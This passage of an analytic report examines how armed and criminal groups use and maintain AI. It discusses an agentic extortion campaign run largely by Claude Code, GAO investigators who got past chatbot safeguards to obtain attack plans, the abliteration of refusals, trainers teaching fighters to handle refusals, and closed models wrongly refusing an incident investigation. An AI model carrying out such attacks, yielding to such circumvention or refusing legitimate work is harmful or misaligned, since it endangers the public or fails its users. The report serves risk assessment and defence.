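| Boko Haram's two factions | Advice on weapons, tactics, planning and security | Repeated interviews with 27 former members | Fairly strong that they used it; weak on how much it helped |
| Islamic State media | Synthetic newsreaders and other propaganda | The published material itself | Strong, but only for propaganda |
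| Islamic State supporters online | Advice on choosing and using chatbots | Publications and an infiltrated forum | Strong that they share advice; weak on what follows |
| Individual plotters and cells | Research and planning | Police and court cases | Fairly strong in single cases; weak on the trend |
| JNIM | Drone attacks | Footage, wreckage and victims | Strong for drones; little or nothing for AI |

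The gaps in the table don't mean that other groups aren't using AI. The public evidence on Boko Haram was also mostly propaganda until Juelich found people willing to talk. Researchers might find similar units elsewhere if they could interview defectors from other groups. But Boko Haram may be unusual, since it is known for adopting new methods quickly and ISWAP is an important part of the Islamic State's network.

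### Skills from war zones

Fighters can also learn by taking part in somebody else's war. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones provide practical knowledge of how to use a technology under real conditions and fit it into existing tactics, which open-source AI can't provide. This knowledge is tacit, and people take it with them when they go home or hire themselves out.

Their main example is Mexico, where cartel drone attacks increased very quickly.

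| Period | Cartel drone attacks in Mexico |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

Attacks rose about twentyfold in the first year and roughly doubled in the next. There were more attacks in the first half of 2023 than in all of 2022, and at that pace the year's total would have been 520. The first jump looks especially large because it starts from only five attacks, and better record-keeping could account for some of the increase.

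In 2025, journalists reported that Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating men with links to Latin American cartels. The men had allegedly joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones. The case illustrates how skills might spread, but it cannot explain the growth in attacks, which Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge came before the reports of infiltration. The jump from 5 to 107 came before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The cartels evidently learned to use drones by other means first, and may have gone to Ukraine to improve.

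Kempkey and colleagues conclude that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has transferred so far. This seems right for the cartels, since the reports are about pilots, with no mention of AI. It is less accurate for Boko Haram, if the interviews are reliable, because trainers taught its commanders how to question chatbots and deal with refusals, which is knowledge about AI. This was still human skill, taught in person by people who had practised it, and the AI itself came from ordinary companies.

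Kempkey and colleagues judge how further transfer from conflict zones would affect the terms of their expected-harm formula. They consider a rise in the number of catastrophic terrorist attempts unlikely, a rise in their success rate "likely or probable" in the near term and "highly likely" as AI advances, and greater severity only a realistic possibility. On the British intelligence scale they use, "likely or probable" means roughly 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. These figures concern only the direction of the change, and they depend on groups obtaining AI systems capable enough to matter. The paper doesn't forecast when that might happen.

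Training plausibly affects whether attempts succeed more than how many are made, because a fighter who returns from a war with drone experience had usually decided to fight before he left. He comes home more competent, and his colleagues can learn from him without travelling themselves. But he alone can't supply drones, parts or a secure place to practise, so his skill will be most useful to a group that already has them.

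### What a state can keep supplying

A state can supply a proxy with both people and parts for years. Iran's support for the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, is among the best-documented cases. The Houthis have fired ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and long-range drones at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea. In 2024, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Yemen reported that the Houthis could not develop and produce such complex weapons without foreign support. It found that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and specialists from Iraq had provided training and technical help, some of it outside Yemen.

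Parts for Houthi weapons travel by sea. In January 2024, the US Navy stopped a small boat near Somalia carrying components for ballistic and anti-ship missiles, including engines, guidance equipment and warheads. The Houthis can make simpler parts and assemble weapons themselves, so an outsider needs to send only what they can't produce. Iran denies arming them, but the equipment that the US and other navies have seized closely matches Iranian designs, and the UN panel based its conclusions on several kinds of evidence.

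Iran's support spares its proxies the problem the Afghan groups had with their Stingers' batteries. A proxy that receives fresh components can keep firing for years. It also gets instructors who can explain new versions.

A state's hardware and engineers would matter most for AI work that a small team with laptops can't do, such as running a very large model privately or maintaining a fleet of drones with recognition software. The Islamic State sponsored ISWAP's use of hosted chatbots without being a state. It needed trainers, satellite links, laptops and a modest budget for subscriptions, which many armed organisations could provide.

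Kempkey and colleagues also consider whether AI could take over part of the sponsor's work, so that a proxy network takes less time to build. They are least confident about this possibility because they know of no case in which AI let groups coordinate in a way that was previously impossible. The Boko Haram study doesn't describe one, since people still did the teaching, mostly in person. A chatbot could plausibly replace some of the follow-up advice that trainers now give, but it couldn't supply hardware such as a missile engine.

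Cutting off outside support would therefore affect the two kinds of capability differently. If Iranian deliveries stopped, the Houthis would eventually run short of the components they can't make. If the Islamic State stopped supporting ISWAP's AI units, they would lose some help with payments and perhaps their satellite links, but their members would still know how to use the tools and could train others. JAS has no such sponsor and reportedly keeps its own AI unit.

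## Criminal groups: use, resale and hired services

Criminal groups provide the strongest test of whether non-state groups can keep AI useful for years, because they earn money, repeat the same kind of job and can buy what they lack. A fraudster can also compare takings from month to month and drop a tool that doesn't make money, while an armed group has trouble telling how much a chatbot added to an ambush.

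Replacing lost accounts costs little compared with what a successful crime brings in. In the earlier example, a group had to replace about 2.9 accounts a month. If each replacement costs $100, one ransom of $75,000 would pay for more than twenty years of replacements. The $100 is an assumption, but even at $1,000 the ransom would cover more than two years. The price of accounts is therefore unlikely to be the reason if criminals fail to keep their AI working.

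### One extortionist and seventeen victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, apparently working alone, who used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. These included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole data, threatened to publish it, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

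Claude did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the operator move through victims' networks, wrote malware and sorted the stolen files. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The operator supplied the goal, standing instructions and a cover story.

Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. The case is good evidence that this holds for breaking in and stealing data, but weaker evidence that it holds for making money, because Anthropic doesn't report that any victim paid.

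Anthropic's staff found the operator through a one-off search, not their routine detection system. They banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity. Another one-off search uncovered a nine-month hacking campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure, probably the work of Chinese intelligence. In 2025, a patient user could evidently keep using a hosted account for a long time.

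### An exploit written with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that several prominent cybercriminals had joined forces to attack many organisations at once. They had a zero-day exploit that let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. It was the first zero-day exploit Google's investigators had found that they believed somebody had developed with AI.

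The investigators inferred this from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, and didn't believe the model was Google's Gemini. The code's style is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the code. Google argues that a model helped find it because the flaw was an error of logic, which language models can spot more easily than older scanning tools.

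People planned the campaign, and they would still have needed valid passwords for each target, because the exploit bypassed only the second step of the login. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' errors probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Google warned the software's developer, which fixed the flaw, so the gang may have lost the exploit before earning anything from it.

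### Mostly preparation

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the users had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. Four in five had used Claude Code.

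This suggests that people still did most of the work inside networks by hand or with ordinary tools. But Anthropic may also have banned many users while they were still preparing, and it would have no record of what they did next.

Guru and colleagues also scored each user from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

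The users' technical skill correlated weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This fits the extortion case, in which the agent did much of the technical work. However, Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and some belonged to state-linked hackers, so the figures don't describe criminals in general. A single gang may also have held several of the accounts.

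### Scam networks in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams, probably from the city of Poipet. Its staff used ChatGPT to invent people, write and translate messages, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it for office work, including keeping records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the people sending the messages may have been trafficked.

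The network still needed people to talk to its targets. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports that its job adverts offered "chatters" in Bangladesh and India a base salary of $800. If that was monthly, one chatter cost as much as forty basic chatbot subscriptions, although such employers may not pay what they promise. Machine translation may have helped the network mainly by letting it hire people who didn't speak their victims' languages.

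Another Cambodian network had automated more of the conversation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, describes the network's fake dating agency, which targeted young men in Indonesia using both an automated chatbot and staff who prompted ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI thought the scam likely defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

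OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases, but Cambodian scammers keep appearing in its reports. A June report (OpenAI, 2025) described a job scam whose staff used ChatGPT mostly for translation, and *Scam operations* (OpenAI, 2025) described more networks from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that October. Nothing shows that the same people ran them all, but scammers as a group kept using ChatGPT despite repeated bans.

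Scammers can keep operating after a ban partly because they don't depend on AI for the whole business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. A scam office that loses its accounts can go back to human translators, or use another company's chatbot, until it gets new accounts.

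| Case | Size of the group | Model | Known duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Apparently one person | Hosted (Claude) | At least a month | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Zero-day exploit, 2026 | Several criminals, number unpublished | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unpublished | The developer fixed the flaw after Google's warning |
| Malicious cyber accounts, 2025–26 | 832 accounts, unknown number of groups | Hosted (Claude) | Bans over one year; time per account unpublished | Anthropic banned the accounts |
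| Cambodian scam network, 2026 | Unpublished, but large enough to manage staff | Hosted (ChatGPT) | Unpublished | OpenAI banned the accounts after a tip from WhatsApp |

The durations are the weakest part of this evidence. A ban shows only when one set of accounts stopped working. None of these investigations shows how soon the same people regained access, which would be the best measure of upkeep.

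The criminals mostly operated without the most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that was a case of distillation. The article describes the cyber cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones".

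### Buying upkeep as a service

A gang doesn't have to maintain everything itself, because other criminals sell accounts, stolen passwords and finished tools.

Commercial resellers of Claude replace accounts that Anthropic bans, and hackers have similar arrangements. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes software that pools many accounts behind one connection, so that users can share the cost and it is harder for the provider to see who is making each request. Other programs register new accounts automatically. Google gives no prices for these tools. Most of its examples involve Chinese espionage groups, but much of the software is publicly available, so criminals could use it too.

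Google also considers the cost of premium models and powerful computing one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI regularly, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). An agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting on a $20-a-month subscription. At the prices the UK AI Security Institute reported for its simulated network attack, a gang attacking a thousand companies once each would pay about $85,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, or about $1,200 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang that wants to use Claude, the stronger model, on that scale has a good reason to steal access to it.

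Criminals gain access to AI by taking over AI accounts or hijacking a company's cloud computing, a practice known as LLMjacking, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder who probably wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran a team of AI agents there. Help Net Security reports that the intruder planned, built and carried out the theft of thousands of logins in under six hours. The intruder supplied a prompt and instructions, and the agents searched for weak systems and fixed problems as they arose. Some of the stolen logins might be used to break into other systems and steal more.

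In September Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. That may have changed, judging by the title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

An attacker with enough stolen logins can keep working after losing some of them. Google found an attacker's server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services, with a dashboard for checking and organising them. If only one in a hundred opened a working AI account, the attacker would have about 238 accounts, and a provider could close dozens of them without interrupting the work.

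Gangs that can't steal keys themselves can work with others who can. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for planting password-stealing code in several popular programming tools, including LiteLLM, which connects software to AI models from different companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP made money from the stolen logins by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

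Some sellers of chatbots for criminals misrepresent their products. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one toolkit, advertised as a custom-built AI for hackers, consisted of public models with their safeguards bypassed. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* describes underground services that claimed to have independent models but relied on commercial ones.

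The customer of such a service can lose access if the seller disappears or if the AI provider cuts the seller off. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of happening in any month. The service then has about an 8% chance of still working after a year (0.81^12), compared with 28% with only one of these risks. Customers are largely paying for the seller to replace banned accounts quickly, which removes most of the extra risk.

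Ready-made attack software is the only product with reliable prices. In ransomware-as-a-service, a developer supplies the program and other criminals use it to lock victims' files. Anthropic found a seller in Britain, active since at least January 2025, who apparently couldn't write the encryption code without Claude.

| Product | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Ransomware program | $400 |
| Full kit, with tools for controlling infected machines | $800 |
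| Tool for hiding programs from antivirus software | $1,200 |

One seller asked three times as much for the tool for avoiding detection as for the ransomware itself. Anthropic gives no sales figures, but these asking prices fit the general pattern that keeping a cyber tool useful can cost more than getting it. Anthropic banned the seller's account, which would make new versions harder to produce but would not affect copies that customers already had.

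The market helps small gangs most, since they can't employ a specialist for every task. But their suppliers may cheat them, get arrested or raise prices.

### Why most known cases involve closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, observed that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. Criminals may prefer closed models because they are better and easier to use. Investigators may also be missing cases that involve open-weight models.

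Criminal groups have good reasons to prefer hosted models. The best open-weight models were still several months behind on cyber tasks in 2026, and a group that runs a large one itself has to pay for hardware it may barely use. Hosted models also come with convenient agent software, such as Claude Code, which four in five of the banned users chose.

Criminals' behaviour supports this explanation. The sellers of those underground chatbots could have avoided bans by using open-weight models, but some relied on commercial ones. Thieves also collect keys to AI services, which would have little value if free open-weight models worked as well. However, the evidence on the chatbots dates from late 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

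These cases may reflect detection bias, because Anthropic and OpenAI found them largely in records of their own services, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no such records. OpenAI also found that more and more of the groups it banned were using several models, so even a hosted provider may see only part of an operation.

The effect on the statistics could be very large. If h is the true share of criminal use that involves hosted models, p is the chance that investigators document a hosted case, and q is the chance that they document one with an open-weight model, then

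hosted share of documented cases = hp / (hp + (1 − h)q)

Suppose investigators document 10% of hosted cases but only 1% of the others.

| True share of hosted use | Hosted share of documented cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 30% | 81% |

With these detection rates, closed models would account for most documented cases even if criminals used open-weight models more than twice as often. RUSI's observation is therefore weak evidence of which models criminals use unless there are estimates of p and q.

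Evidence from outside the providers' records is a better test but is scarce. Google found the zero-day exploit by examining the attackers' code, but couldn't identify the model. In another case, malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic could make the connection because it had a record of what Claude wrote. If the developer had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had the samples but no conversation to match them with.

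Malware that contacts a model while running is more informative, because its code can reveal which model it uses. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* reports that by November 2025 Google had found at least five malware families that used AI. The models included Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, which is open-weight, so investigators do sometimes detect the misuse of open-weight models. But five families are too few to estimate what share of misuse involves such models, and the hackers named were working for states. This kind of malware is also more likely to use a model on a server, since a large model won't fit inside a small program.

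Both explanations are probably partly right. Gangs seem likely to actually prefer hosted models for difficult intrusions, because a better model can save them time and failed attempts. For scam messages and translation, a small open-weight model is often good enough, so there could be a lot of undocumented use, though the publicly known cases can't show how much.

The bias would get worse if providers became better at banning criminals, because some would switch to downloaded models and no longer appear in the providers' reports. A fall in documented misuse could then mean that criminals had stopped using AI or that they had switched to models providers can't monitor. Computers seized in ordinary criminal investigations would provide a fairer sample, since police usually seize them because of the crime, regardless of which model was used. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory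 powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely.

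## How the risk of proliferation is assessed

Known cases are too few, and depend too much on where investigators look, to show how often groups misuse AI. People who assess the risk therefore have to work out what a particular kind of group could do with a particular model. A full assessment has five steps:

1. Name the actor, including its skills, money and patience.
2. Name the harm, because a fraud and a chemical attack require different things.
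3. List what the actor lacks, such as data, equipment or know-how.
4. Estimate how much the model would help with those gaps, compared with what the actor could already use.
5. Estimate how many actors would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would do.

### Describing the actor

Zhang's taxonomy, published in June 2026, is a detailed attempt at the first step. It grades an actor on six attributes, which he drew from research on terrorism, biological weapons and cybersecurity.

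| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds automated workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Makes technical breakthroughs |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Has some expertise and can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Has intuitive mastery |
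| Organisation | One person, or two to four who share every job | About 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | Over 100 people, with formal ways of preserving knowledge |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that somebody else controls | Its own purpose-built equipment | Large, permanent facilities | (no fifth tier) |
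| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

A profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, from each row. Zhang doesn't add up the tiers, because two actors with similar totals can need very different help. For the radicalised microbiologist, who already knows the biology, he suggests giving planning tasks to people with doctoral training. For the criminal gang of five, which knows little about its targets, he suggests measuring whether a model speeds up research on a target over several sessions.

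The evidence for the tiers is uneven. The organisational tiers draw on a study of 254 cases of terrorist groups, but Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary because so few operations have cost that much. For time, he combines the planning periods of terrorist attacks with data from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before being detected. The median stay in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12% of intrusions lasted over six months. Planning an attack and staying in a network are different stages of an operation, so he uses these figures only as a rough guide.

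The taxonomy also leaves out upkeep. It records what resources an actor has, but not how quickly they run out or whether the actor can get more. A gang with $1 million in savings falls into the same tier as one that earns $1 million a year, and the top tier for time covers both a seven-month plot and a fifteen-year insurgency.

### How developers describe the people they worry about

Many AI developers publish frontier safety policies, which set out the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor from twelve of these policies, as they stood in April 2026. He looked at two kinds of harm: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

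| Developer | Actors described for weapons | Actors described for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, better-resourced teams with expert support | None |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
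| Magic | Non-experts and experts | An attacker at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Microsoft | People with some scientific education, and experts with doctorates | Actors ranging from low-skilled to expert and well-resourced |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia | None | None |

Magic's description of a cyber attacker is unusually specific, but it leaves out the attacker's organisation and infrastructure. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, while the Emirati company G42 describes an individual with only introductory experience of biology. If both companies reported that a model gave beginners no dangerous help, they could mean quite different people.

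The choice of actor also affects how testers should run a test. Zhang asks whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 23% with five attempts and 99% with a hundred. A hundred attempts would be realistic for a patient group that has the resources to run them and can recognise the right answer. A novice might still pick a wrong answer from the hundred.

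Google DeepMind's policy shows how a profile can inform a decision about security. The company argues that the actors who would gain the most help with such weapons are unlikely to match RAND's third tier of attackers in their ability to steal a model. This is a reason not to insist on the most expensive security against those actors, as long as the model stays private. If another company publishes an equally capable model, they could get similar help without stealing one.

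Zhang found that major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not published descriptions of this kind. This omission is serious because developers can't recall an open-weight model if they have misjudged who will use it. He proposes that developers fill in all six attributes before testing, and that an independent body check their work and keep a public register. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason, so that they can't change the question after seeing the results. Developers could still disagree about which actors matter, but other people could see where they disagree.

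### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the amount by which a model increases risk beyond what people can already do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

The estimated risk added by a new model depends on the baseline, which is difficult to choose. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of success with ordinary internet search, 5% with existing AI models and 6% with the new one. The new model adds 4 percentage points compared with internet search, but only 1 point compared with existing models.

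A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to use the second baseline, because withholding the model won't do much if a group can already download something nearly as useful. But if every developer reasons this way, ten releases that each add 1 point will add a total of 10 points without any developer reporting a large increase. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the risk should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline from before these models existed.

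Open-weight releases make the problem worse because they raise the baseline permanently. The baseline should include only capabilities the group could use for as long as it needs them. A hosted model whose provider would ban the group next month is a good substitute to use for a week of planning but a poor one for a year-long campaign.

The baseline also depends on the actor. A model adds less to a microbiologist's knowledge of biology than to a beginner's, so Zhang argues that results from different companies can't be compared unless each names the actor it had in mind. He gives the example of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arose because they assessed different attributes.

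An uplift trial, such as the laboratory trial in Massachusetts, directly measures the difference AI makes by comparing people with and without it. Most other tests examine only what a model produces, so readers have to estimate what people could do without AI.

### The GAO's attack plans

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, tried to plan attacks using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, all four provided information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two helped with a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two with attacks on the electrical grid. Each model's safeguards activated, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained their plans in less than 12 hours per model.

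FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers didn't know about the tests. GAO's investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that one design would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. GAO judged the plans largely viable, although some answers contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a model overlooked and a date that didn't match the intended event.

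These four tests are good evidence that experienced people could defeat the safeguards on leading hosted models within a day, but they are too few to establish how often. If each test had a 50% chance of working, all four would work about 6% of the time (0.5^4), so the success rate for investigators like these was probably above half. The rate for other people could be much lower.

The tests are much weaker evidence of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the models assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. The tests had no comparison group, so they didn't measure the time saved. Anthropic questioned whether the models had any advantage over ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work.

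It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the model. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and that OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from. In terms of Zhang's taxonomy, the investigators spent very little time, but they may have had more relevant knowledge than most small cells.

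FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm". That seems a fair warning, but GAO didn't assess whether a real attack would succeed. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user. He expects AI agents to take over more of the practical work, as some already do in cyberattacks.

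One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. A suspension that late would not have stopped someone from planning a single attack, though it could still have prompted a call to the police. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

The companies say their safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not independently verify this. Repeating old requests also makes a new model look safer than it is, because a real user would change an unsuccessful request and try again.

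Juelich considers GAO's findings alongside her interviews with former members of Boko Haram. The two sources are partly complementary, because GAO has a record of what the models provided and her interviewees had carried out real attacks. Neither source measures how much difference AI made. GAO has accepted a request from Congressman August Pfluger to study how AI has changed extremists' abilities, but it was still waiting for staff when MeriTalk reported on the request.

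### What a refusal score measures

For its benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models, many more than GAO did, using hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. It scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, giving more weight to more dangerous subjects. According to CBS News, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

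Three in five models failed, but the rule is strict because one full answer is enough to fail. If a test contained 100 requests about mass-casualty subjects and a model had a 1% chance of fully answering each one, it would fail 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). A strict rule makes sense when a user can keep asking, but a model that fails may still refuse almost all requests.

According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that a benchmark score shows only how readily a model answers, not whether anyone could use the answer. A weak model that readily gives useless advice can score worse than a strong model that rarely answers but provides dangerous help when it does. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Homeland Security News Wire article on the benchmark's pilot run, also distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help, from how readily it shares information.

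That article reports that almost a third of the models' answers in the pilot provided "meaningful uplift". "Uplift" has a weaker meaning there than in the laboratory trial, because the pilot rated only the answers.

Open-weight models can be modified to remove their refusals, a process called abliteration. The clearest result is that every abliterated model failed, while ordinary open-weight and closed models had similar scores. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 after abliteration. Abliterated versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release, so the original model's score is a poor guide to what a group will be able to download that week. Assessors should test an open-weight model without its refusals before its developer publishes it.

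Hugging Face, the largest public site for downloading models, objects to treating "abliterated" (modified to remove refusals) as a synonym for "harmful", because refusals can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models. A low refusal score is therefore a sign of possible misuse, but it doesn't show what most users do with the model.

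Reassuring test results are also weaker evidence than alarming ones. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. A tester who fails to get dangerous help may have asked badly, stopped too soon or used poor agent software. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, even after extensive tests, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

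### From a model's answers to expected harm

A model's answers to dangerous questions cause harm only if somebody acts on them successfully. Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempts by the success rate and the severity. Small increases in all three can therefore produce a large increase in expected harm. If AI raised attempts by 20%, success by 50% and severity by 10%, expected harm would almost double (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.98).

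Kempkey and colleagues rate how likely each of their terms is to rise, rather than estimating its size. They see a "realistic possibility" of greater severity, which means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%. They also separately assess several ways conflict could increase terrorism. They accept that this could make the total too low if the pathways reinforce each other, or too high if they count a shared cause, such as the spread of capable AI, more than once.

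The three terms can also affect one another. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 10% chance of success, and AI persuades five less competent groups to try, each with a 2% chance. The expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.1. An assessor who applied the 10% rate to all fifteen groups would predict 1.5.

Rare attacks can account for most of the expected deaths, which an average severity doesn't show. If 99% of successful attacks kill 5 people and 1% kill 5,000, the average is about 55 deaths, and over 90% of the expected deaths come from the rare attacks. This is a strong reason to assess biological weapons separately from bombs and fraud. Kempkey and colleagues say that the true effect of conflict on terrorism could be lower than they judge or significantly higher, particularly for biological attacks.

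The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, co-written by Juelich and published in October 2026, assumes that the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack has already happened. It then examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. A profile of the attacker leaves out these mistakes, but they matter because the same cell may be harmless or dangerous depending on which models other people have made available to it.

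The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may happen. The predictions are useful because they are easier to check than a judgement that some rate will "probably" rise. But nobody can test them until the first attack happens, and one attack would be a small sample.

### A worked example with upkeep

An assessor can add upkeep to the three-part model by asking whether the group will keep its capability for as long as the plan requires. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real group.

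| Attribute | Small cell | Structured organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts (tier 1) | Builds workflows around models (tier 3) |
| Knowledge of the field | Can follow a protocol (tier 2) | Can plan an approach (tier 3) |
| Organisation | Six people with an informal leader (tier 2) | Sixty people under central command (tier 4) |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources (tier 1) | Its own equipment (tier 3) |
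| Money | $20,000 (tier 2) | $2 million (tier 4) |

Each group considers two plans. One requires two weeks of planning help (tier 3 for time), and the other is a campaign that requires the model for twelve months (tier 5). The capability includes everything the group needs to go on using the model, such as accounts, machines, money and people. Suppose the cell has an 80% chance of keeping it through each month and the organisation has a 95% chance. If every month is alike and neither group can replace what it loses, then

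chance of keeping the capability = (monthly chance)^(number of months)

After a year, the cell has about a 7% chance of still having its capability (0.80^12), and the organisation has about 54% (0.95^12).

Suppose also that either plan has a 20% chance of success without the model and 30% with it, and that the model is no help if the group loses it early. Then

chance of success = 20% + (chance of keeping the capability × 10 percentage points)

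| Group and plan | Chance of keeping the capability | Increase in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Small cell, two weeks | 89% | 8.9 points |
| Structured organisation, two weeks | 97% | 9.7 points |
| Small cell, twelve months | 7% | 0.7 points |
| Structured organisation, twelve months | 54% | 5.4 points |

The organisation gains only slightly more than the cell from two weeks of help, but nearly eight times as much from a year of it. The example assumes the same uplift for both groups to isolate the effect of upkeep. In practice, the organisation might also make better use of the model.

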